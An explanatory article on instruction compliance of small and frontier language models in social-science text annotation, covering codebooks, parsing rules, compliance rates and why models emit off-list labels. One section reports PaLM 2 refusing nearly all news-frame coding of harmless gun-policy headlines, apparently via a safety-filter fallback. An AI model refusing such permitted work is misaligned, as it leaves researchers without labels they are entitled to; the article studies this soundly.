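# How well small and frontier language models follow instructions when coding text for social science

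## What counts as following annotation instructions?

Text annotation, which social scientists also call coding, means assigning each text in a collection to one of a set of categories that a researcher has fixed beforehand. A political scientist might want to know which news reports from Pakistan describe a riot, or whether the replies to a rumor on social media support or deny it. Students and paid crowdworkers used to do most of this by hand. Many researchers now use large language models, programs that generate text in response to written instructions, because they are fast and cheap. However, *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), which reviews 93 papers on the practice, finds that a large fraction of them recommend automated annotation without rigorous validation.

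A model can return the right answer inside three sentences of unwanted explanation, or a permitted answer that contradicts the researcher's definitions. Studies differ on which of these they count as failures to follow the instructions.

### From codebook to data table

The researcher starts from a codebook, a document that names the categories, defines them and gives rules for hard cases. The category names form the label set, the complete list of answers the model may return. The definitions matter because projects can define the same word differently. Halterman and Keith (2025), in *Codebook LLMs*, give the example of "protest". The Crowd Counting Consortium, which records protests in the United States, excludes labor strikes from its definition, while CAMEO, a scheme for coding political events, includes them. A coder who relies on the everyday meaning of the word will miscount protests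 for one project or the other.

Halterman and Keith tested three codebooks. The shortest, for American protests, has about 600 words and 8 categories, and the longest, for sentences in party manifestos, has about 3,900 words and 142 categories. The third, BFRS, covers political violence in Pakistan under 12 categories. Its entry for RIOT gives the label, a one-sentence definition (a violent clash between sizeable groups, or a single crowd that becomes violent), a clarification that neither group can be a state force, and a note that clashes with the police belong in a different category. It also includes two short news items, one that fits the category and one that does not.

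The preprint of *Codebook LLMs* (Halterman and Keith, 2024) reproduces one case in full. The prompt, which is the text the model receives, contained the whole BFRS codebook, then a report about schoolboys whose demonstration ended in scuffles and gunfire at a barricade, and then a reminder to write the best label "with no other text". The model, Mistral-7B, generated VIOLENT_POLITICAL_DEMONSTRATION, followed by two paragraphs of explanation and a stray "Therefore". A parser, the program that turns raw output into a label or a score, matched the start of the output against the label set and kept the label. In an actual project, that label would fill one cell of a data table with one row per report, and would then be used in counts and regressions. Someone who sees only the table cannot tell that the model broke the instruction to write no other text.

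Researchers call this zero-shot prompting: the prompt holds instructions but no coded examples, apart from any illustrations already in the codebook.

### Why a text generator can return anything

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software picks one. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) describes annotation as text completion in which the desired outputs form a predefined set of labels, and suggests that social scientists think of the model as an "expanded logistic regression". The comparison is helpful, except that a logistic regression over three categories can return only those three, while a language model has a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens and can return any text, even when the prompt lists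 the permitted labels. The researcher can prevent this with constrained decoding, which blocks every continuation that would not lead to a permitted output.

Instruction tuning makes the request work most of the time. A model that has only learned to continue internet text may respond to a question with more questions. Developers train it further on pairs of instructions and suitable responses, still by next-token prediction, until it tends to continue an instruction with an answer. Outsiders often know little about how a particular model was tuned. All the models that Halterman and Keith tested had been instruction-tuned, but the most detailed account they found for Mistral-7B was that its developer had used public instruction datasets.

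The "7B" in the name means the model has seven billion parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. The parameter count determines what hardware a model needs. At 16 bits per weight, a 7B model's weights take up 14 gigabytes. Quantization stores each weight at lower precision, and at 4 bits the total falls to about 3.5 gigabytes.

"Small model" here means one that a researcher can run on a single machine, usually with weights that anyone can download. The sizes that fit this description keep changing. Halterman and Keith chose models of 7 to 12 billion parameters because they fit on a consumer graphics card. Two years later Hilbig (2026), in *Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs*, ran models of 14 to 31 billion on one laptop. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) tests smaller open models, of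 0.15 to 9 billion parameters. Outside annotation, *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) sets the limit for small models at 10 billion and the threshold for large ones at 70 billion, so Hilbig's largest model fits neither group.

The term "frontier model" dates just as quickly. It means one of the strongest models at the time of a study, usually one that is available only through a company's service and whose size is undisclosed. Atreja, Ashkinaze and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Design Matters for Computational Social Science Tasks but in Unpredictable Ways*, compared ChatGPT (GPT-3.5-turbo) and Google's PaLM 2 with Falcon-7B, whose model series led a well-known ranking of open models in June 2023. They left out GPT-4 and Claude because of cost, so their commercial models were not the strongest on sale even then. By September 2026, the commercial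 models in such a comparison were GPT-5.6 and recent versions of Claude and Gemini. A finding about "small" or "frontier" models therefore means little without a date and, where one exists, a parameter count.

### The ways an output can fail

Atreja and colleagues published examples of model outputs that did not follow instructions. The table gives one for each main type of failure.

| Failure | What the task required | Model | Output |
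|---|---|---|---|
| Label not on the list | One of five grades of sentiment, such as "very negative" | PaLM 2 | negative |
| Missing label | A score for each of four named stances toward a rumor | Falcon-7B | (0.5) |
| Arbitrary text | The stance of one tweet toward another | Falcon-7B | Mike Pence is a hypocrite. |
| Broken numerical rule | Scores for news frames, summing to 1 | Falcon-7B | Politics: 0.8, Public opinion: 0.8, Society and culture: 0.8 … |
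| Refusal | The frame of a news headline | PaLM 2 | I'm not able to help with that, as I'm only a language model. |

Some of these outputs are more usable than others. "Negative" gives the direction of the sentiment and lacks only the degree, so a researcher willing to merge categories could still use it. The bare "(0.5)" could belong to any of the four stances. The full news-frame output gives six frames the same score, for a total of 4.8, so it doesn't rank any of them above the others.

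Some failures don't fit neatly into one type. Halterman and Keith report that Mistral-7B, when coding party manifestos, returned IMMEDIATE_PERMANENT_RESIDENCY_FOR_NEW_SPOUSES_POSITIVE, a category it invented in the exact style of the codebook. For another sentence it returned WELFARE_POSITIVE "or" EDUCATION_POSITIVE, two permitted labels where the task allowed one. In *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (2024), GPT-4o answered in Polish 14 times when the text to be rated was in Polish, although the prompt listed English labels. In eight other cases, with very short texts or questions, it asked for more input. Those eight responses lack a label but are hardly refusals, since in a refusal the model declines to code the text.

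The general term for all of these is invalid output, which means any output from which the study's parsing rule cannot extract a permitted answer. The definition must refer to the parsing rule, for reasons explained below.

### A valid label can still be the wrong one

Compliance means returning output in the requested form, such as exactly one label from the label set, whether or not the label is correct. Accuracy means agreement with human coders' labels. Codebook adherence means choosing a label by the supplied definitions rather than by what the label's name usually suggests.

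In one of Halterman and Keith's examples, the model's output is compliant but is neither accurate nor consistent with the codebook's definition. A news report describes an army post that came under heavy gunfire two days after a Taliban deadline had expired. Mistral-7B labeled it ATTACK_ON_STATE. The output is compliant because the label is on the list and the parser could read it. It is inaccurate because the human coders had chosen GUERILLA_ATTACK_ON_GOV_FORCES. It also breaks the definition, because the codebook reserves ATTACK_ON_STATE for attacks by another country's armed forces, and the model's own explanation described the Taliban as non-state entities. In ordinary English, an attack on an army is an attack on the state, and the model seems to have used that meaning instead of the codebook's.

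The human label in this case looks a little doubtful too. The codebook assigns gun battles between soldiers and militants to conventional attacks, and the report mentions gunfire answered with artillery. Accuracy measures agreement with human coders, who also depart from codebooks. When Halterman and Keith reread samples from their three datasets, they disagreed with the original human label in 4%, 8% and 10% of cases.

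The opposite case, in which a model assigns the correct label without following the instructions, is harder to spot. Mistral-7B correctly assigned PEACE to a manifesto sentence in favor of "peaceful negotiations", but a model that never consulted the definitions could have done the same by matching words. When a label's name and definition both suggest the same answer, a correct label is weak evidence that the model followed the definition. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, therefore attached definitions to different labels and observed whether the predictions followed the name or the definition.

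A compliance figure covers only the instructions that researchers choose to enforce. Halterman and Keith's prompt ruled out any text besides the label, but Mistral-7B almost always added an explanation, so nearly all its outputs would fail if the prompt were applied literally. Halterman and Keith did not count explanations as non-compliance, which is sensible because a parser can remove them.

### The compliance rate

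The compliance rate is the number of compliant outputs divided by the number of texts submitted. Suppose a researcher submits 1,000 tweets, 600 outputs contain a usable label, and 480 of those labels agree with the human coders. Compliance is 60%. Accuracy is 80% if the researcher excludes the invalid outputs and 48% if they count as errors.

Studies differ in whether they count unusable outputs when measuring performance. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* scores an unreadable answer as wrong, while Atreja and colleagues and Hilbig compute performance over usable outputs only. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) also leaves invalid answers out of its accuracy figures, but warns that high agreement among the valid ones does not establish that a model reliably produces an answer to evaluate. When unusable outputs are excluded, a model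 with 80% accuracy has coded 48% of all items correctly if 60% of its outputs are usable, and 79% if 99% are.

The failure rate also depends on the unit counted. *What Changes When Fact-Verification Scores Improve?* (2026) flags a claim if either of two answers about it is invalid. If each answer failed independently 5% of the time, that method would flag 9.75% of claims. Batching, which means requesting labels for several texts in one prompt, has a similar effect. If the response to a batch of ten texts is too malformed to parse, the researcher loses all ten labels to one error.

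### Four parsers, one sentence

A model asked to code a tweet's stance toward a policy as favor, against or none might return "This tweet is not in favor; it is against". Any human reader would record "against". Four common parsing rules handle this output as follows.

| Rule | Test applied to the output | Compliant? | Label recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | The whole output equals one permitted label | No | No label |
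| First match | The earliest permitted label in the text becomes the answer | Yes | favor |
| Any permitted label appears | At least one permitted label occurs somewhere | Yes | The rule does not choose one |
| Exactly one permitted label appears | One permitted label occurs, and no other | No | No label |

None of the four rules recovers the answer. Exact match and the exactly-one rule lose data by discarding a clear statement. First match is worse because it records the opposite of what the sentence states, and nothing in the table shows the error. The any-label rule is fine as a quick test of whether a model keeps to the vocabulary, but it cannot be used to fill a data table.

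Taking the last label would work here. The parser in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* does this so that an early guess in a long chain of reasoning does not override the final answer. But if the sentence were reversed to "It is against; it is not in favor", the last match would be wrong and the first would be right, because string matching ignores negation. The alternative parser in *What Changes When Fact-Verification Scores Improve?* treats any output with a negation marker or conflicting labels as invalid, a cautious approach that discards some good answers.

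Of the four rules, exact match gives the lowest compliance rate on a given set of outputs, the exactly-one rule gives the same rate or a higher one, and first match and any-label tie for the highest. This is because an output that equals a label contains exactly one label, and an output that contains exactly one label contains at least one. A study can therefore raise its compliance rate by switching to a looser rule, without changing the model or the prompt.

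The ordering assumes that no label contains another, but in some real codebooks one does. BFRS, for example, has both ASSASSINATION and DRONE_ASSASSINATION. An exactly-one rule that matches substrings finds two labels in the valid answer DRONE_ASSASSINATION and rejects it. Halterman and Keith report a related error, in which the model wrote COUNTER_PROTEST and their parser recorded PROTEST. Numbered answers can cause the same problem, so *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) matches whole numbers to avoid reading "10" as "1".

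Published studies use different rules, and some use more than one. Halterman and Keith took the first match as the model's prediction and used the any-label rule to test whether a model kept to the list. Atreja and colleagues required a unique label, but for numerical scores they required at least one valid label and scores that summed to between 0.99 and 1.01. The numerical rule wrongly passed a PaLM 2 output that scored only one of the five sentiment grades, at 0.99. It also wrongly failed a ChatGPT output that gave all four stances as percentages adding up to 100, apparently because the parser searched for decimals between 0 and 1.

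### How much the parser can matter

The largest differences in scores come from outside social science, but the same problem can affect any task with a fixed answer format. *When the Ruler is Broken* (2026) used two parsers to score the same 50 outputs from a 1.1-billion-parameter model on a security-log task. The model's measured accuracy at identifying threat types was 0% with a strict parser and 76% with a lenient one. The model had written the field name in a form that the strict parser discarded. Accuracy on a second field, whose name matched what the strict parser expected, was 58% with both parsers, which is good evidence that the parser alone caused the difference.

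In *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026), a strict parser rejected 58.3% of 6,175 true-or-false outputs from one configuration, while a relaxed parser that searched for the answer anywhere in the response rejected 1.9%. With the relaxed parser, overall accuracy rose from 85.7% to 90.2%. On one group of true claims, however, it fell from 79.1% to 71.5%, because many of the recovered answers were wrong and the strict parser had excluded them from the score. The choice of parser therefore affects which texts are counted in the accuracy figure, as well as how many.

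A strict parser can also reverse a ranking. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) applied two parsers to the outputs of 12 frontier models and several models trained for the study. Under both parsers, 2.2% of the frontier models' outputs were unreadable. For one of the trained models, the figure was 13.2% under the strict parser and 0.5% under the other, because the model had switched to an equivalent word in front of its answer. It therefore appeared to comply far less often than the frontier models under the strict parser, but somewhat more often under the other.

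Two studies that used the same version of Mistral-7B to code manifesto sentences reported very different rates of non-compliance. Halterman and Keith checked 62 outputs by hand and judged 45% non-compliant, counting double labels and invented ones. Mishra and colleagues used a parser and found about 6% invalid when the prompt contained the codebook. The parser does not explain all of the gap, because the prompts also differed. Halterman and Keith supplied the full codebook of 142 categories, while Mishra and colleagues generally showed the model 30 codebook entries at a time, from a reduced set of 49 labels. The published figures are not enough to separate the effects of the parser and the prompt.

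*Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) says that it is generally hard to separate compliance with a format from correctness without the extraction code and raw outputs. Checking the parser by hand is an easier safeguard. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* did this for 200 random responses and found that its extraction was right 98.5% of the time.

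### Size is rarely the only difference

Much of the practical interest in compliance comes from researchers who want to know whether a small model on their own machine can replace a commercial one. If a study finds that a 7-billion-parameter model complies less often than a commercial one, size may be the cause, but the two models usually also differ in training, release date and how the researcher accesses them.

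Differences in training alone can produce very large gaps in how often models return invalid output. In one of Mishra and colleagues' tests, three models of nearly the same size were given the same task on 200 manifesto sentences. Gemma-7B returned invalid output 43.5% of the time, Mistral-7B 8.5% and Llama-3-8B 0.5%. The test used reassigned definitions, an unusual prompt, so these rates may not carry over to ordinary coding. Commercial models do not always do better than small open ones. *Can Small Models Reason About Legal Documents?* (2026) found that 5.9% of legal classification outputs from Anthropic's commercial model Haiku could not be mapped to a valid answer, compared with almost none from Qwen2.5-7B.

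Release dates confound the comparison between small and frontier models because instruction-tuning methods change from year to year. Comparing Falcon-7B, released in 2023, with a commercial model from 2026 would measure three years of progress along with any effect of size.

Differences in how researchers access and run the models are easy to overlook. In Hilbig's benchmark, the local models relied on formatting instructions in the prompt alone, while the commercial models ran with their providers' settings for constrained output. At least four of the five local models also ran in a compressed 4-bit version. Only 95 of 147,825 outputs were unusable when each prompt held a single text, so this setup can hardly have affected Hilbig's main results, but it would favor the commercial models in a study with more failures. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text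 Annotation* points out that commercial models may also change without notice, so a measured compliance rate may not hold a few months later.

Comparing models of different sizes from one developer removes some of these problems. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) did so on multiple-choice tests, with mixed results. On MMLU, a broad exam of school and university subjects, the parser failed on 94.1% of answers from the 1.7-billion-parameter EuroLLM and 1.2% from the 9-billion version. In the Apertus family, it failed more often on the 70-billion model than on the 8-billion one, at 2.6% against 0.8% on MMLU and 21.2% against 4.9% on the harder GPQA test. Even models from one family may have had different training, so these comparisons don't fully isolate the effect of size.

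## How often did the models of 2023 fail, by size and task?

In a study begun in June 2023, Atreja and colleagues gave one small model and two commercial ones the same texts and prompts, and counted how often each returned an answer in the requested form. Earlier evidence on compliance consisted mostly of examples, such as ChatGPT answering "neutral" or "mixed" when a prompt allowed only "positive" or "negative". The study's figures are a useful baseline for judging later models.

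The figures below come from the study's June 2024 preprint, which tested three models. The published version, *What's in a Prompt?* (Atreja, Ashkinaze and colleagues, 2025), appeared a year later at ICWSM, a conference on web and social media research, and added GPT-4o. In both versions, the main conclusion about compliance is that it depends on the prompt and is lower when the prompt asks for numerical scores instead of labels.

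### The experiment

The models were Falcon-7B, GPT-3.5-turbo and the chat version of Google's PaLM 2 (chat-bison-001), all instruction-tuned. The texts came from four existing datasets with human labels.

| Task | Texts | Labels | Human coders | Prompts | Outputs per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 3,480 social media comments | 2 | Crowdworkers | 16 | 55,680 |
| Sentiment | 2,210 movie reviews | 5 | Crowdworkers | 8 | 17,680 |
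| Rumor stance | 1,675 pairs of tweets | 4 | Crowdworkers | 16 | 26,800 |
| News frames | 1,301 headlines | 9 | Expert scholars | 16 | 20,816 |

Each model produced 120,976 outputs, for a total of 362,928. These outputs cover only 8,666 distinct items, because each model coded every item 8 or 16 times.

The 16 prompts are all the combinations of four choices. A prompt could include definitions of the labels or omit them, ask for a label or for numerical scores, ask for an explanation or forbid one, and use a standard or a concise wording. Sentiment had only eight prompts because the dataset came without definitions. GPT-3 wrote the concise versions, which have about half as many words. Atreja and colleagues checked by hand that nothing had been lost, but in their published list of prompts, the four concise stance prompts that were supposed to contain definitions don't contain any.

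A few of the standard prompts are also hard to obey. One stance prompt requires each of the four classes and its score on a separate line, but also requires the whole response on the first line and an explanation on the second. No output could satisfy both requirements. The parser was less strict than the prompt, since it discarded the explanation and looked only for labels and numbers.

Outputs for label prompts had to contain exactly one permitted label. This rule fits the news-frame task poorly, because the prompt allowed a second frame where a headline seemed to need one. The analysis still treated the task as having a single answer, as earlier work on the dataset had done. The mismatch probably had little effect on the results, since GPT-3.5 scored 99.9% on the label prompts for this task. Either the parser accepted a second frame or the model almost never gave one.

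The rule that scores must add up to about 1 also doesn't suit the toxicity prompts, which asked for a single number, the probability that the comment is toxic. A valid answer of 0.2 would fail the rule. Falcon-7B and the other models did well on these prompts, so the study must have used some other test for them.

### Compliance by model and task

The preprint reports compliance by prompt feature, and each feature splits the outputs into two equal halves. Averaging the compliance rates of the two halves gives the overall rate for each model and task.

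| Task (number of labels) | Falcon-7B | PaLM 2 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity (2) | 87.7% | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| Sentiment (5) | 62.1% | 84.8% | 99.1% |
| Rumor stance (4) | 44.3% | 85.7% | 99.8% |
| News frames (9) | 51.4% | 20.6% | 94.2% |

*Mean compliance over all prompts, computed from the preprint's figures.*

The best models failed far less often than the worst. On rumor stance, Falcon-7B returned about 14,900 unusable outputs out of 26,800, and GPT-3.5 returned about 56. GPT-3.5 had the highest rate of usable outputs on every task, and that rate never fell below 99.8% when the prompt asked only for a label. For a researcher who wanted one label per text and could pay for GPT-3.5, invalid output was already a minor problem in 2023.

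Falcon-7B was the least compliant model on three of the four tasks. It failed on about one output in eight when there were two labels, and on 38% to 56% when there were more. Atreja and colleagues report that it often ignored the instructions and generated arbitrary text. On the fourth task, news frames, PaLM 2 did much worse than Falcon-7B.

A single overall figure would hide most of these differences. Across all outputs, compliance is 68% for Falcon-7B, 81% for PaLM 2 and 99% for GPT-3.5, but 46% of the outputs come from toxicity, the easiest task to comply with. When each task is weighted equally, compliance falls to 61% for Falcon-7B and 73% for PaLM 2.

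### Is it the number of labels?

Falcon-7B complied more often with two labels than with more, but its compliance didn't fall steadily as the number of labels rose. Compliance was lowest with four labels, higher with nine and higher again with five.

Compliance tracks the number of labels less closely when the score prompts are excluded. With label prompts only, Falcon-7B complied 87% of the time on toxicity (two labels), 83% on sentiment, 72% on stance and 83% on news frames (nine labels). The correlation between the number of labels and compliance is then almost exactly zero, compared with about −0.6 when all prompts are included, though four tasks are too few for either correlation to mean much. Most of the drop after two labels therefore comes from the score prompts, which asked for one number on toxicity but a number per label on the other tasks.

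The effect of the number of labels can't be separated from other differences among the four datasets, because each number of labels occurs in only one dataset. In the stance task, the model has to judge how one text relates to another, which Atreja and colleagues consider harder than judging a tweet's attitude to a fixed target. The toxicity labels are "yes" and "no", which any chat model produces readily, while one of the frame labels is "School and public space safety". Short, common labels may also be easier for the parser to find, because a model that ignores the instructions and rambles is more likely to write "no" than the full name of a news frame.

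No single ranking of the tasks by difficulty explains how often all three models complied. With label prompts, Falcon-7B complied 83% of the time on sentiment and 72% on stance, while PaLM 2 complied 77% of the time on sentiment and 97% on stance. PaLM 2 failed on sentiment at least partly because it used the wrong words. For one review about a fish out of water, all four of the label-prompt outputs that the preprint lists give "negative" without a grade. GPT-3.5 was least accurate on sentiment, at 41%, but nearly always returned a permitted grade.

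To isolate the effect of the number of labels, a researcher would have to code the same texts with lists of different lengths, for instance by sorting the same movie reviews into two, three and five grades of sentiment. The researcher would also have to choose the label names carefully. Replacing the five grades with "positive" and "negative" would make PaLM 2's outputs for the fish review valid, but only because the model was already using those words, not because the list is shorter.

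### PaLM 2 and the gun headlines

PaLM 2's 20.6% compliance rate on news frames is the lowest in the table, and Atreja and colleagues attribute it to frequent refusals. They don't report how many of the failures were refusals, but the breakdown by prompt supports their explanation. PaLM 2 complied with 19% of label prompts and 22% of score prompts, and the gap should have been larger if the output format were the problem.

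Definitions mattered far more. Compliance was 40% without them and 0.7% with them, or about 76 usable outputs out of 10,408. On rumor stance, adding definitions was associated with a much smaller drop, from 91% to 81%.

The likely reason is the subject. The headlines come from research on news coverage of gun violence in the United States, and every prompt for the task lists labels such as "Gun rights", "Gun control", "Mental health" and "Race and ethnicity", with definitions that mention shootings, gun violence and mental illness. Even a headline about a vote in a state legislature would have reached PaLM 2 in a prompt containing these words.

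The refusal shown earlier, with its phrase "I'm only a language model", is a stock sentence, so the model itself may not have been declining. In *Error in Vertex AI Text-bison & Chat-bison model*, a thread on Google's developer forum, the user KannanG03 reported getting the same sentence from chat-bison after asking about a document. Someone replied that it was a "fallback response", usually triggered by a poor-quality prompt, an unsupported language or location, or a safety filter. The filter is the most likely trigger here, because the language was English and prompts with nearly the same wording worked on the other three tasks.

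The PaLM service's safety filter could also block harmless material. By default, it blocked content with a medium or high probability of being unsafe, according to Google's *Safety settings*, a guide to the text version of the service. The GDELT Project asked a related PaLM model to summarize an ABC evening news broadcast, and the service blocked all five attempts, according to *Large Token LLMs*, the project's post on summarizing television news.

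PaLM 2's result on the toxicity task fits this explanation poorly. The model complied on 99.6% of outputs, even though the comments came from a dataset of hateful, offensive and toxic posts. A filter that allowed those comments but blocked headlines about gun policy would have to be much more sensitive to some subjects than to others. That is possible, but the preprint doesn't test it.

If a filter screened what passed between the researcher and the model, the 20.6% reflects how Google's service was configured in 2023. It is then little evidence of whether PaLM 2 could follow the instructions, and no evidence about the effect of model size. Researchers could adjust some of the filter settings in the text version of the service, so the same model might have coded many more of the headlines under different settings.

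### Valid labels that were mostly wrong

Falcon-7B gave a valid label for 44% of the rumor stance data, but only about 7% of those labels matched the human ones.

The next table compares accuracy on valid outputs with the share of all outputs that were both valid and correct. The first column of figures shows the score a coder would get by giving every text the most common human label.

| Task | Commonest label every time | Falcon-7B | PaLM 2 | GPT-3.5 |
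|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 83% | 28% / 24% | 82% / 82% | 71% / 71% |
| Sentiment | 29% | 29% / 18% | 53% / 45% | 41% / 41% |
| Rumor stance | 84% | 7% / 3% | 61% / 53% | 62% / 62% |
| News frames | 29% | 38% / 19% | 62% / 13% | 61% / 57% |

*Accuracy on valid outputs / correct share of all outputs. The first of each pair is from the preprint; the second and the baseline are computed from its figures.*

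Falcon-7B's score of 7% is well below the 25% expected from random guessing among four stances. Human coders labeled 1,405 of the 1,675 pairs in this dataset "comment", meaning that the reply takes no clear position on the rumor. A model can score as low as 7% only if it hardly ever chooses that label. Falcon-7B must have labeled nearly everything "support", "deny" or "question", and a researcher using those labels would have found much more dispute over the rumors than there was.

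Falcon-7B had its highest compliance rate on the toxicity task, where 88% of its outputs were valid, but its labels carried almost no information about the texts. It labeled between 78% and 92% of comments as toxic, depending on whether the prompt asked for an explanation, while crowdworkers had labeled 17% that way. Falcon-7B agreed with the crowdworkers 28% of the time. A coder who labeled 85% of the comments as toxic at random would agree with them about 27% of the time.

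Accuracy can also overstate a model's performance when the model overuses one label. *Navigating Prompt Complexity for Zero-Shot Classification* (2023) tested an open model based on Meta's LLaMA that often chose the majority category, such as "not sarcasm". This raised its accuracy but lowered its macro-F1, a score that averages performance across categories, weighting rare and common ones equally. On rumor stance, answering "comment" every time would beat all three models on accuracy, but its macro-F1 would be 0.23, against 0.44 for PaLM 2 and 0.38 for GPT-3.5. Falcon-7B had a macro-F1 of 0.07, so it did worse than constant "comment" answers on both measures.

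PaLM 2 had the highest accuracy of the three models on news frames, at 62%, and Atreja and colleagues call it the best-performing model on all four tasks. But that accuracy covers only the headlines for which it gave a usable answer, and these may have been easier or harder than the rest. It gave so few usable answers that it coded only 13% of all the headlines correctly, compared with 19% for Falcon-7B and 57% for GPT-3.5. For a researcher with 1,301 headlines to code, GPT-3.5 was the better choice, even though its accuracy was slightly lower.

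### What one small model can show about size

The experiment is good evidence that Falcon-7B was a poor coder, but much weaker evidence about small models in general, because Falcon-7B was the only one tested. Google and OpenAI had not disclosed the sizes of PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5, so compliance cannot be plotted against parameter count. The 74-point gap between PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5 on news frames is larger than any gap between Falcon-7B and GPT-3.5, and it is unlikely to be due to size.

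Atreja and colleagues warn against generalizing to other models, and explain that they tested only three because of limited computing resources and restricted access. They report that Falcon-7B's compliance fell drastically as prompts became more complex, for instance when they asked for scores. Differences between developers can't explain that drop, since it occurred within one model. But it doesn't show that a larger Falcon would have done better, because the study didn't test the larger models in the series.

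Ziems, Held and colleagues (2023) provide some indirect support for an effect of size. In *Can Large Language Models Transform Computational Social Science?*, they tested 13 models on about 25 tasks, including stance, emotion and hate speech, and concluded that the benefits of language models grow with scale. But they measured how well the models performed the tasks, which can be very different from how often a model returns usable output, as Falcon-7B's toxicity labels show.

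The results are also limited by the age of the three models, which were all available by June 2023. For 18 later models that *Large Language Model Hacking* covers, some with only about 1 billion parameters, the share of unusable outputs is close to zero on most tasks.

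## Why do models return labels that are not on the list?

Listing the labels in a prompt doesn't stop a model from generating other text. It can start with a word that doesn't begin any permitted label, or write a permitted label and then add more text.

### One token at a time

Most labels take more than one token. To return "very negative", a model has to generate "very", then "negative", and then a special token that ends the output. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities at each step, and each step depends on the prompt and on everything generated so far:

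P(very negative, end) = P(very) × P(negative, given "very") × P(end, given "very negative")

In ordinary generation, the software picks one token at a time and never compares complete labels, so it can return an unlisted label even when most of the probability is on listed ones. Suppose the permitted negative grades are "very negative" and "somewhat negative", and the model gives the first token a probability of 0.35 for "very", 0.25 for "somewhat" and 0.40 for "negative". The two permitted openings add up to 0.60, but software that always takes the most probable token will write "negative". This may be why PaLM 2 gave ungraded answers in the sentiment task, although the outputs alone can't confirm it.

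Small spelling differences can arise in the same way. The codebook for political violence in Pakistan has the label GUERILLA_ATTACK_ON_GOV_FORCES, with one R. The more common spelling has two, and Halterman and Keith use both spellings in their supplement. A model that wrote the common spelling would choose the right category but return a label that isn't on the list. Halterman and Keith don't report this error, but a researcher who uses exact matching should check the codebook for unusual spellings.

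The software doesn't go back and revise a token once the model has generated it. Halterman and Keith point out that because labels are so short, a wrong first token means a wrong label. The model may then continue from that token into a label that isn't in the codebook, as Mistral-7B did with a manifesto sentence that promised to "grant immediate permanent residency to new spouses entering Canada". Its label repeated most of those words in order, joined them with underscores, and added POSITIVE, an ending that many labels in the codebook share. Each word was a reasonable continuation of the last, since PERMANENT follows IMMEDIATE in the sentence, but nothing checked whether the complete label was in the codebook. The human coders had chosen MINORITY_GROUPS, which has no word in common with the sentence.

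Models can return two labels because they also predict when to stop, and they may predict more text after the first label. For a sentence about financial support for poor university students, Mistral-7B wrote WELFARE_POSITIVE and then continued with "(or EDUCATION_POSITIVE, depending on the specific focus of the party's manifesto". The human label was EDUCATION_POSITIVE. If Mistral-7B had stopped after the first label, its output would have followed the instructions but been wrong.

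Sometimes the model continues the text instead of coding it. When asked a question about stance, Falcon-7B returned "Mike Pence is a hypocrite." This doesn't answer the question, but it is a plausible next line in a thread, since tweets on the internet are usually followed by more tweets. Instruction tuning makes this less likely, and so can the way a prompt ends. Halterman and Keith's full example prompt ends with "Label:", so a category name is the natural continuation.

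### Finding the list in a long prompt

To copy a permitted label, the model has to use the part of the prompt that contains it, which it does through attention. For each token, the model computes three vectors (lists of numbers) called a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of the tokens before it, turns the results into weights that sum to 1, and combines the values in those proportions. A token with a large weight strongly influences what comes next. No share of the weight is set aside for label names, so more weight on the definitions, the examples or the text to be coded leaves less for the labels.

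The manifesto task's codebook is 5,145 tokens long by Llama 3's tokenizer, compared with 2,083 for political violence and 721 for American protests, while the typical passage to be coded has only 16 words. Halterman and Keith cite earlier findings that models make poorer use of material in the middle of a long prompt. The closing lines seem to matter. When they removed the final reminder to write only a label, Mistral-7B's weighted F1 on political violence (an average of per-category scores, weighted by category size) fell from 0.53 to 0.42. They don't report how much of that drop came from invalid outputs.

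A long codebook may also not fit in the prompt. OLMo-7B, one of the four models in the study, accepts at most 4,096 tokens, so any prompt short enough for it would have left out some of the manifesto categories.

Mishra and colleagues provide more direct evidence that the list itself matters. They gave Mistral-7B eight coded examples for each manifesto sentence, chosen for their similarity to it, but no list of labels. The eight examples contained about four different labels on average, so the model had to generate the name of any other label without having it in the prompt. Their parser found no valid label in about 16% of the outputs. When they added the 49 label names to the same examples, the figure fell to about 4%.

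### The legal-labels test

Halterman and Keith tested Mistral-7B, OLMo-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and the 12-billion-parameter Mistral-NeMo. Their "legal labels" test checks whether any label from the codebook appears in the output. They ran it only on the political violence codebook because other tests in the same group needed worked examples, which only that codebook had.

Three of the models did well, but OLMo-7B did so much worse across this group of tests that Halterman and Keith dropped it from the rest of the study. They plot the scores without printing them, so there is no published figure for its failure rate on legal labels. Size can't explain the poor results, since OLMo-7B has about as many parameters as Mistral-7B. The limit of 4,096 tokens can't explain them either, because the political violence codebook fits within it. Halterman and Keith did not look into why OLMo-7B failed, though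 they had chosen it mainly because its developers document its training unusually well.

After this test, they concluded that their models almost always returned valid labels, and they left generation unrestricted. However, the test is easy to pass because it accepts an output with two labels, and they ran it on a codebook with only 12 labels. The 45% noncompliance on manifestos, reported earlier, came from reading Mistral-7B's outputs by hand. The same check found almost no failures on the other two codebooks.

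| Codebook | Labels | Outputs read | Categories in the sample | Noncompliant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political violence | 12 | 24 | 12 | 0% |
| Protest | 8 | 50 | 5 | 2% |
| Party manifestos | 142 | 62 | 50 | 45% |

The samples are small. No failures in 24 outputs is compatible with a true failure rate as high as about 12%, and the 2% for protest is a single output. But the manifesto figure is 28 of 62 outputs, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 33% to 57%, so chance can't explain the gap between it and the other two.

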